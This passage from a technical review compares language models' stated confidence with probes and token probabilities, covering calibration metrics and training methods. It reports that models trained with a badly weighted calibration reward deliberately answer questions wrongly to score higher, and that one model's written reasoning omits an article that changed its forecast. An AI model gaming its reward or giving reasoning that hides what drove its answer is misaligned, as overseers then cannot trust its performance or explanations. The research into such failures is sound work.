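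Xia and colleagues tested this by predicting each model's failures to name a word from the other five models' average failure rate on the same word. This baseline had an area of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the probes on the model's own activations. They conclude that the probes mostly pick up difficulty shared across models. They still consider a probe useful because it needs only a single pass through one model, whereas the baseline requires running five others and marking their answers against a key. The models' own ratings of how likely they were to recognize the word predicted failure at or near chance level.

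The probe may still contain some self-knowledge even though the baseline scored higher, because a weak signal can be specific to one model. Questions on which models differ are a better test. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and different training data. They trained each to predict its own success, then looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model predicted an average probability of success of 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. The predictions therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

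In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used each model's own activations to predict whether it answered correctly, and compared this with predictions from the other two models' activations on the same questions. On the full test sets, the model's own activations generally had no clear advantage. In one case where they did, that model's activations were also the best predictor of the other models' correctness, which suggests better representations in general rather than self-knowledge.

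When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over probes on the other model's activations on factual questions. This advantage appeared for all three models on all three factual datasets, and grew from the early and middle layers onwards. Its size is hard to interpret because the two models always have opposite results on these questions, so any information in the other model's activations about that model's own success misleads the probe, a disadvantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use.

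There was no advantage on math problems, even where the models disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage on factual questions comes from memory retrieval, which differs between models depending on what each has stored.

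## Reading the report: what stated confidence preserves and loses

Anyone who can send a model a prompt can measure its stated confidence, without access to activations or token probabilities. But how the researcher asks affects what the ratings can show.

### Numbers, labels and bets

Researchers most often ask the model to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, but some offer verbal labels instead. Ghosh and colleagues used five, from "certain" to "no idea", and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. A number from 0 to 100 has an agreed meaning as a probability, so researchers can calculate calibration error from it directly. With labels, they must first assign each one a probability, and the calibration error depends partly on the values they choose.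 AUROC2 requires only that the labels be ordered.

A model can also express its confidence through a bet instead of words or numbers. In another format that Ghosh and colleagues tried, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a pass scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points, so a model that maximizes its score should answer only when p is above 2/3. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) puts the threshold at t. Each bet records only whether the model chose to answer, so one penalty gives one point on the type-2 ROC curve. Drawing more of the curve requires repeating the questions with other penalties.

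A bet also measures how the model handles risk, which may have little to do with its ratings. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that current models may fail to turn stated confidence into risk-sensitive choices. The five Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested rated 13,121 of 15,000 answers at 90 or above, then declined the bet on 26.8% of those questions. At a 90% chance of being right, the bet is worth 0.7 points on average, so the ratings and the choices can't both reflect the same estimate.

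Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared ratings with later choices more systematically. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated each answer in a separate step. They then saw the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. Ratings on a ten-label scale predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in area under the curve. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in most cases.

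Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. The gap alone doesn't establish this, as Kumaran acknowledges, because a model that abstains whenever its rating is low would produce the same gap even if the rating were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. Stronger evidence comes from removing the part of stated confidence that it shares with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, but predicted correctness only at close to chance.

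The researcher must also decide whether to ask for the rating in the same reply as the answer. This takes less compute, but the request is then part of the prompt and may affect the answer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request, accuracy didn't change, but the average probability that base models gave to their chosen answer rose from 0.569 to 0.617 with one prompt and from 0.596 to 0.617 with another. Instruction-tuned models showed no significant change. Asking in a separate step can't affect the answer, but the model is then judging a piece of text in its prompt, as it does with P(True).

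### When nearly all the ratings are the same

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It gives 950 answers a confidence rating of 95 and the other 50 a rating of 60. In the best case, all 50 low ratings fall on wrong answers. The remaining 250 wrong answers still have the same rating as every correct one, so five in six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are ties. AUROC2 is then 1/6 + ½ × 5/6 = 0.583, and the ratings remove about 10% of the uncertainty about correctness. Both figures are upper limits for these ratings, even if a probe on the same model could identify every error.

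More generally, if the share of ratings below the top value (s) is smaller than the share of wrong answers (w), AUROC2 cannot exceed 0.5 + s/(2w). In Kumaran's data, more than 98% of the 0–100 ratings that Gemma 4 31B gave on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, were exactly 100. None of the four models got more than half of those questions right, so w was at least 0.5 and the AUROC2 for Gemma's ratings could not exceed about 0.52.

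No later analysis can remove this limit. Recalibration would replace every 95 with the same lower number, so the ties would remain. Meta-d′ and the information measures are computed from the same counts. Asking more questions only makes the estimate of the low score more precise.

Some of the missing distinctions are lost only when the model writes the number. Suppose it gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.97 after one answer and 0.55 after another, with the rest on 8. It will usually write 9 both times, although the average digit is 8.97 in the first case and 8.55 in the second. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, calculated such averages for Qwen3-8B. On math problems, the written numbers had an AUROC2 of 0.644 and the averages had one of 0.765. On programming problems, the figures were 0.690 and 0.782. The average is an internal signal that a reader cannot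 recover from the text alone.

### How the scale changes the result

Confidence ratings can be informative even when they take only a few distinct values. The 200 answers used earlier to draw the type-2 ROC curve had only three levels and an AUROC2 of 0.74. The usefulness of the ratings depends on how the answers are spread over the levels, and *Rescaling Confidence* (Dai, 2026) tested whether the choice of scale affects this spread. Six models answered questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, then rated their confidence in each answer on one of several scales.

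On the 0–100 scale, the models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values accounted for at least 78% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at exactly 100.

| Model | Share of three most common values, 0–100 | Meta-d′, 0–5 | Meta-d′, 0–20 | Meta-d′, 0–100 | Meta-d′, 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
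| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 78.2% | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 81.5% | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.6% | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-30B | 90.3% | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.85 |

The 0–20 scale gave the highest meta-d′ for every model, between 2% and 10% above the 0–100 scale. Dai recommends the 0–20 scale as an alternative to the standard format, but the improvement closes little of the gap to a good internal signal.

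The larger differences in the table are harder to interpret because of how Dai calculated meta-d′. Dai first rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1, then counted ratings above a threshold, 0.9 in one version, as high confidence. With that threshold, a rating of 95 counts as high on the 0–100 scale, where it becomes 0.95, but low on the 60–100 scale, where it becomes 0.875. A model that wrote the same numbers on both scales could therefore get different values of meta-d′. On the 0–5 scale, only the top rating counts as high. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is fairer because 19 out of 20 and 95 out of 100 fall on the same side of the threshold.

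Dai's M-ratios were also highest on the 0–20 scale. But none of the three question sets was a two-choice task, so these ratios lack a sound baseline. For example, Llama-4-Scout's M-ratio rose from 0.76 on the 0–100 scale to 0.83 on the 0–20 scale, while its meta-d′ rose only from 1.52 to 1.55. Most of the apparent gain in efficiency would have to come from a fall in d′, even though Dai found that accuracy hardly changed.

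The models preferred round numbers even when the range was unusual. When Dai asked for a rating from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of the ratings were multiples of five, although only 19% of the whole numbers in that range are. Between 9% and 21% of the ratings were well outside the range. Bunching also makes the calibration error depend on how the answers are binned. For GPT-5.2 on the general-knowledge questions, the error was 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins that each held the same number of answers. On the 0–20 scale, the two methods differed by 0.006.

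Dai interprets the results as evidence that models pick familiar number tokens instead of translating a continuous estimate into a number. The preference for multiples of five supports the claim that models pick familiar tokens. However, the digit averages that Fan and colleagues calculated suggest that a graded estimate can underlie the familiar numbers, at least in Qwen3-8B.

### Three ways for a report to agree with the internal signal

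So far we have compared ratings with correctness. Zhang and colleagues compared ratings with the model's token probabilities. They argue that calibration should be reported alongside two measures of how well the ratings and probabilities agree: association, which is their correlation across questions, and magnitude agreement, which is how close they are in value.

For example, suppose a model's token probabilities for three answers are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Ratings of 8, 9 and 10 out of 10 would correlate perfectly with these probabilities but would be too high by 0.2 each time. Ratings of 7, 7 and 7 would be closer, and well calibrated if the model is right 70% of the time, but would not show which answer is most doubtful.

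On the eight classification tasks, which had fixed answer options, the average correlation across individual questions was the 0.135 mentioned earlier. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each signal for every combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between the means was 0.48. Much of this correlation arose because instruction-tuned models had higher values of both signals. Among those models alone, the correlation between the means was zero. The low correlation across questions is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

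Instruction tuning worsened calibration and raised the average distance between the signals from 0.241 to 0.271. It did not clearly improve the association between them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the fact that instruction-tuned models' ratings and token probabilities are often close to the maximum.

On two tasks with free-form answers, they compared the ratings with semantic entropy instead. The correlation reached 0.59 for one instruction-tuned model on trivia, but was mostly close to zero on questions about a passage of text.

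A high correlation between a model's ratings and its token probabilities can mean little. In one task, models had to pick the humorous misspelling of a famous name. Their accuracy was fairly low, but their ratings followed their token probabilities unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both signals reflected how familiar the spelling looked.

The ratings also changed in response to text unrelated to the question. With the ordinary prompt, three models gave an average rating of 8.43 out of 10. Praise for an earlier answer raised the average to 8.81, harsh criticism to 8.61, and nonsense, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster, to 8.65. Since criticism and nonsense also raised the ratings, the models were not simply adopting the user's opinion of them. The correlation between the ratings and token probabilities fell from 0.266 to between 0.130 and 0.178. Telling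 the models to base their ratings on their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel that carries only part of the internal signal to the user. A regression across models, tasks and prompts fits this view. Ratings that were more spread out correlated better with the token probabilities but were further from them in value. The stronger correlation is partly arithmetic, because ratings that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly with anything. Stated confidence can still be useful. In a small experiment, GPT-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times, and the researchers chose the final answer by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% with votes weighted by a three-level confidence label, and 78.3% with votes weighted by a 0–10 rating.

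A model's report loses part of the internal signal, and the toaster experiment shows that it also adds things that were not in that signal. Kumaran's results suggest that ratings include a readiness to commit that has little to do with correctness. We therefore can't tell from a correlation of 0.135 how much was lost and how much was added.

### Training on the model's own success rate

Training might repair a report that fails to convey information the network has. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave almost every answer near-maximum confidence. On 1,000 held-out trivia questions, its ratings had an AUROC2 of 0.554. Probes on its activations reached up to 0.837, so the activations held information about whether answers were correct that the ratings did not convey.

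The model answered 2,000 other trivia questions ten times each. The researcher converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and trained the model to give its most common answer followed by that percentage. Following a preregistered plan, the researcher kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%. The model had almost no examples of doubt to learn from, and its AUROC2 fell to 0.509 after training. Under the preregistered rules, the experiment had failed and should stop.

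The researcher then tried again with all 2,000 questions. AUROC2 rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The new ratings were essentially all either 95% or 5%. Of the 498 answers rated 95%, 77.1% were correct, and of the 494 rated 5%, 22.3% were correct. Both ratings are too extreme, which implies a calibration error of about 0.18.

This second attempt was not part of the registered plan, and it used one model and one training run. Accuracy on the trivia questions also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training data are probably not the reason, because accuracy fell just as much in the filtered version. The ratings therefore apply to different answers from the original model's, and some of the gain may come from answers that are easier to judge.

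The term "self-consistency" is also misleading here. It normally means agreement among a model's answers, which can be measured without an answer key, but the targets in this experiment count correct answers. A wrong answer that the model repeats ten times would score 100% for self-consistency, but its target was 5%. The study's comparison with the "raw" ten-sample signal (AUROC2 of 0.999) is misleading too, because that signal had already been checked against the key.

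### Rewarding calibrated numbers

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's sampled replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes RLCR, a method that rewards both the answer and the stated confidence.

In the version that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use, z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and the reward is:

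R = z − (c − z)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence c equals p. The model therefore gets more reward by stating its true chance of success and by finding answers that are more likely to be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that both properties have been proved for a class of such rewards.

The first term of the reward is essential because without it, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. The best average reward is then −p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with only the confidence term in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets. Doubling the weight of the confidence term is risky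 too. The best average reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and ½, so the model does better by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hard questions and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. With equal weights, accuracy stayed close to that of a model rewarded only for correct answers.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to bets. A stated confidence of c can represent accepting every bet with a threshold t below c and declining the rest. Suppose each bet gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, and has weight 2(1 − t). The total is then 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. A single number can therefore replace a series of bets if the model uses the scale finely enough.

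That condition often fails, even after training. Wang and colleagues sampled three recent models and found that fewer than 5% of their ratings were below 0.5, whether the answers were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward ratings that the model produces, and it reinforces each rating in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If a model writes 0.95 in 98% of its replies, it gets very little feedback about ratings such as 0.4. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, the calibration error fell but AUROC2 did not rise.

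Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples with a wide and balanced range of ratings. Each target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of the particular answer. Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that uses the whole scale. The results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight math benchmarks and eight on other subjects, were:

| Training | ECE, math | AUROC2, math | ECE, other subjects | AUROC2, other subjects |
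|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

RLCR alone raised AUROC2 on the math benchmarks by about 0.1, so bunching limits how much the reward can improve confidence reports but doesn't prevent improvement. Wang and colleagues also repeated the full procedure with different scales. On math, AUROC2 was 0.796 with the labels low, medium and high, 0.841 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, 0.861 with steps of 0.05 and 0.863 with steps of 0.01. Steps of 0.05 give 21 levels, as many as Dai's 0–20 scale, and the finer scale added almost nothing.

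*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning. Fan and colleagues replace written numbers with two reserved tokens. They take the probability of one relative to the other as the confidence and train that value directly. On math, this gave users 372 usable cutoffs for deciding which answers to accept, compared with 15 for RLCR. But this confidence is a trained internal signal, which users see only if the software displays it.

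All of this training used questions with checkable answers, and the models in the table were trained only on math. On the other subjects, the full procedure cut the calibration error by more than half, but AUROC2 rose only from 0.657 to 0.713. The trained model's ratings on those subjects are much less inflated, but only slightly better at showing which of its answers are wrong.

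## Comparing the internal signal and the report on the same answers

Training can make a model's ratings more informative, but a higher AUROC2 doesn't show how much of the model's internal information the ratings still leave out. Measuring that requires comparing the ratings with an internal signal on the same answers.

### What makes the comparison fair

Comparing the two signals on the same answers is hard because models do not always give a usable rating. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, had two reasoning models answer 1,000 questions from each of four factual collections, ten times per question. A probe could score nearly all the answers, but Qwen3-14B gave a readable confidence number after 98% of its answers on one collection and only 72% on another. Each signal's results come from the answers it covered. If a model tends to omit the number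 when a question is hard, the probe is tested on questions that are harder on average than those used to test the ratings.

Comparing the signals on the same answers can change the result. When Ghosh and colleagues used every available answer, the calibration errors of stated confidence, a probe and agreement among samples were within 0.007 of each other. On the 842 questions that all three signals covered, the errors ranged from 0.037 to 0.070.

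Both signals also need to be scored against the same correctness labels, but even then the labels can favor the probe. A probe learns any quirks of the grading program that produced its training labels, such as a penalty for long answers, and this raises its score on test questions graded by the same program. The model's written ratings don't get this advantage because the model hasn't learned from those labels. Checking some labels by hand shows how serious the problem is. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 and found five errors, all correct math answers that a program had marked wrong.

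The test questions must be new to the probe. If the model answers each question several times, all the answers to a question have to go in either the training set or the test set, or the probe may recognize questions from its training data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses every answer as test data by dividing the questions into groups and training one probe for each group on only the other groups. Each probe then scores the answers in the group left out of its training. A researcher who tries several confidence prompts should also choose between them on data separate from the test set, as when choosing which layer to probe.

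Treating the signals unequally distorts comparisons of calibration most. Training on correctness labels fits a probe's scores to actual success rates, while researchers often use the model's ratings unadjusted. Platt scaling treats the signals equally by fitting a logistic curve that converts each signal's scores into probabilities, using the same separate set of answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two probes with four signals from the model's outputs. Before Platt scaling, one probe had the lowest ECE and the other had the lowest Brier score. Afterwards, the output signals did much better on ECE, and the best probe's Brier score was only slightly lower than the best output signal's (0.184 versus 0.187). Platt scaling normally leaves AUROC2 unchanged because a rising curve keeps the scores in the same order.

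The comparison also needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two areas. An easy batch of questions can raise both areas, so their separate intervals may overlap even when one signal is reliably better. To account for this, the researcher can use a paired bootstrap, which involves drawing questions at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, calculating both areas on that set and subtracting one from the other. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Sarfati and colleagues keep all the answers to each question together when resampling, because answers to the same question are not independent.

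### A worked comparison

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A probe sorts the answers into likely right and likely wrong, and the model states high or low confidence in each:

| Signal | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: likely right | 480 | 80 |
| Probe: likely wrong | 120 | 320 |
| Stated confidence: high | 570 | 340 |
| Stated confidence: low | 30 | 60 |

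When a signal has only two levels, the area under its type-2 ROC curve is (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2. The probe has a hit rate of 480/600 = 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 80/400 = 0.2, so its area is 0.80. Stated confidence has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.85, so its area is 0.55. With this many answers, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.25 would run from about 0.22 to 0.28 even if the errors in the two areas were independent.

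The entropy of correctness is 0.971 bits. Of the 560 answers that the probe marks as likely right, 85.7% are correct, which leaves 0.592 bits of uncertainty. Of the other 440, 27.3% are correct, which leaves 0.845 bits. The weighted average is 0.703 bits, so the probe provides 0.971 − 0.703 = 0.268 bits of information about correctness. The same calculation for stated confidence gives 0.971 − 0.950 = 0.021 bits, about 8% of what the probe provides.

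This percentage depends on the scale. The report's area is 0.05 above chance and the probe's is 0.30, so by that measure the report has a sixth of the probe's advantage.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the two signals catch the same errors. If the ratings add nothing to the probe, the two signals together provide 0.268 bits, the same as the probe alone. At the other extreme, the 60 wrong answers with low stated confidence might all be among the 80 that the probe missed, and the 30 correct answers with low stated confidence might all be among those that the probe marked as likely wrong. Together, the signals would then provide 0.54 bits, twice as much as the probe alone.

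*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much activations add to a predictor that already uses several signals from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, they raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The intervals for all four gains were above zero. For Qwen, the identifier itself already gave an area of 0.983 on the second task, which left little room for improvement.

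### Why some gap is expected

A model computes its stated confidence from its activations, and computing on a signal cannot add information to it. This is the data-processing inequality. If C is whether the answer is correct, A is the set of activations that the report depends on, and R is the report, then:

I(C; R) ≤ I(C; A)

The model turns many thousands of numbers into one of a few familiar ratings, so the report probably loses some information. But the inequality still allows the report to be more informative than a probe. The probe also computes its score from activations, often from one layer at one token, while the model can draw on every earlier token when it writes its rating. The ratio in the worked example could therefore be above 1 for another model.

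The same inequality applies to the step from text to activations. With fixed weights, the activations follow from the text of the question and the answer, so they can't contain more information about correctness than the text does. Whether "1814" correctly answers the question about Norway depends only on the question, the answer and the historical facts, so a reader with unlimited knowledge and computing power could judge it from the text alone. Under the standard definition of information, then, we can't infer what the network has worked out from the fact that its activations contain information about correctness.

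### Information that a limited reader can use

The relevant quantity is how much information a limited reader can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain the opponent's plans, because enough computation would break the code, but they are useless to someone who can't break it. Decrypting a message adds no information in the standard sense, but it greatly increases the information a person can use.

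Their definition starts from a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply, such as all logistic regressions. Each rule f takes an input x and gives a probability for each outcome y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best rule in the set:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f\[x](y) over the rules f in V

Usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with having no input:

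I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information. V must include rules that ignore the input, so usable information is never negative.

We can therefore estimate usable information from a probe's log loss on new answers. If the probe in the worked example gives its two groups probabilities of 85.7% and 27.3%, its loss is 0.703 bits, again a reduction of 0.268 bits from 0.971. This is a minimum, because another rule in the set might do better. The result also depends on which rules the set includes, since a small neural network may extract more information than a logistic regression. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates become more accurate with more data, but richer sets of rules generally need more data for the same accuracy.

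Readers of the report also need to know how often the model is right at each level of confidence to gain the 0.021 bits in the example. Suppose the model writes "95%" for high confidence and "60%" for low. A reader who takes these numbers at face value does worse than one who ignores them and assumes every answer has a 60% chance of being right, with an average log loss of 1.61 bits rather than 0.97.

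Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase through computation, so it can measure what the network contributes. The researcher compares what a simple reader can predict from the activations with what it can predict from the question alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the best baseline using the prompt and the question's category, and these differences were within the noise. A different model's activations are another useful baseline, and Ashuach and colleagues found that they usually did about as well as the model's own.

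### Labels that the model never saw

A probe is also trained on thousands of marked answers, from which it learns what distinguishes correct answers in the activations. The model usually has no record of which of its answers were correct when it writes its ratings. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what the probe learned from the labels.

One way to investigate this is to train the model to report its confidence, using targets set with and without the answer key. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and measured how many agreed with the most common one. In the main version, they used the answer key to convert this agreement into a success rate and trained GPT-4.1-mini to state that rate as its confidence. In another version, they used the agreement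 itself as the target.

On new school math questions, the original model's ratings had an AUROC2 of 0.53. Training raised it to 0.76 with the answer key and 0.79 without it. Across three sets of questions, the difference between the two versions was −0.01, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.01. The answer key did improve calibration, lowering the ECE by 0.27. Accuracy hardly changed, so better answers do not explain the gain in sensitivity.

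In this case, the model learned to give much more informative ratings without correctness labels, because the variation in its answers already contained the necessary information. But the training changed the model's weights, so it may have created a new way of estimating confidence instead of teaching the model to report an existing estimate. The improvement was also narrow. On questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions, AUROC2 rose by only 0.05 on average. The trained model was also no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, although one would expect a general estimate of confidence to improve both the ratings and these choices.

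### Calibration and resolution on 842 questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared the signals using the Brier decomposition. With a for the overall accuracy and the other symbols as in the formula for the ECE, the full equation is:

Brier score = a(1 − a) + Σ (n(b)/N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))² − Σ (n(b)/N) × (acc(b) − a)²

The terms are, in order, the outcome variance, the calibration error and the resolution. The outcome variance is the same for every signal tested on the same answers. In the worked example, the resolution is 0.084 for the probe and 0.007 for stated confidence, again a ratio of about 8%.

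For the 842 questions, which came from tests of factual recall and math, the outcome variance was 0.202.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Resolution as a share of outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 16% | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.002 | 0.052 | 25% | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 31% | 0.147 |

Agreement among samples had the worst calibration but the best Brier score, because the methods differed much less in calibration than in resolution.

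Stated confidence had 61% of the probe's resolution. This ratio probably overstates how informative stated confidence was about individual questions. The probes were trained to predict whether a model's answers would agree, and probes trained to predict correctness might have recovered more. The researchers also rescaled each signal separately for each combination of model and task, which let every signal reflect how hard the combination was on average. If these averages contributed 0.020 to each resolution, removing them would leave 0.012 for stated confidence and 0.032 for the probe, and the ratio would fall to 37%.

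The result also depends on how the researchers asked for the ratings. The comparison used the five verbal labels, which had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the same models' ratings from 0 to 100, and 0.247 with their decisions to accept or decline the bet described earlier. The correlation between the numerical ratings and the decisions was −0.069. The researchers had set 0.60 in advance as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The numerical ratings varied too little to correlate strongly with anything, since 87% of them were 90 or above. But that doesn't explain the weak correlation between the labels and the decisions, so the size of a gap may depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

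Another test compared the probes with a classifier that used only the words in the question, giving more weight to rare ones. On factual recall, the classifier predicted disagreement among the answers at least as well as the probe in nine of eleven combinations of model and task. This comparison used the earliest layer at which each probe became informative, usually only 5% of the way through the network. At the best layer, the probe's area under the curve was 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the classifier's in all eleven combinations, although picking the best of 21 layers exaggerates this advantage. The classifier's results therefore cast doubt on the idea that the first few layers already contain an assessment of the question, but later layers may still contain one.

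### When the report ranks answers as well as the probe

The forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues at Goodfire and Eternis shows that a gap in sensitivity is not inevitable. The researchers compared EF-8B, a model Eternis had trained to forecast events, with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which they did not train further.

| Model | AUROC2, probe | AUROC2, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
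|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe may be better calibrated than the stated confidence on EF-8B partly because the probe was trained on the outcomes of earlier forecasts, while the stated confidence was not recalibrated.

For the GLM models, the probe did better than the report on both measures. But it used activations from the model's reasoning, which sometimes included the answer or a probability before the final reply. When the researchers removed these cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still led by 0.110 in AUROC2 (interval 0.069 to 0.149). GLM-4.7-Flash's probe led by 0.055 (interval −0.006 to 0.111), which could be due to chance. Only 423 of the original 2,960 answers remained in that test.

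Training on forecasts may explain why EF-8B's report did so well, since its prompt offered a reward for accurate probabilities. But the models also differ in other ways. EF-8B's ratings were also much less informative on some new topics, with AUROC2 falling to 0.587 on questions based on Al Jazeera news.

The researchers also recalibrated the stated confidence in a test on 145 competition math problems with four answers each. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC2 of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best other signal, the token probability of the whole response. After training that rewarded calibrated confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. But the recalibrated stated confidence then had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The better choice therefore depends on whether a user wants to find the most doubtful answers or to know the chance that a particular answer is right.

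In the study by Xi and colleagues, the probe did better than the model's own ratings on all 24 comparisons of AUROC2, ECE and Brier score. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the best probes outperformed stated confidence in three subject areas. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. On one of Xi and colleagues' collections, Qwen3-14B's ratings were far too high, with an ECE of 0.529 compared with 0.014 for the probe. But the ratings still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC2 of 0.812 compared with 0.913 for the probe.

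The probe succeeded mostly by separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. When Xi and colleagues compared only correct and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's area was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for the other model, no better than counting how often each answer occurred. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. A large gap across questions can therefore mostly reflect information about difficulty, some of which may be available from the question itself. In contrast, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that, early in a model's reasoning, the activations added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but could still separate a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question.

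### Changes that the reasoning does not mention

Sarfati and colleagues also compared the probe with EF-8B's written reasoning. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt and checked whether the forecast changed. The stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the reasoning text changed no more than it would between two runs with the same prompt.

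In those 107 cases, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. The researchers call the probe a lie detector for this reason, but the name is misleading because the model's stated probability also reflected the missing article, even though its explanation did not.

### A gap measured with very few errors

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models that answer questions about images. The models had to identify the food in each of 100 photographs from four options. Ferdous repeated the test with 18 degraded versions of the photographs, such as blurred or darkened ones. The internal signal was the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer.

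Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On the original photographs, the AUROC2 was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability. Both figures depend on a single error, because the model got 99% of the answers right. Each figure is the share of correct answers that had higher confidence than that one wrong answer. Ferdous gives an interval of 0.86 to 0.97 for token probability, but resampling one error can't show whether token probability would also be low on other errors.

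Conditions with more errors provide better evidence:

| Condition | Wrong answers | AUROC2, stated | AUROC2, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately dark | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
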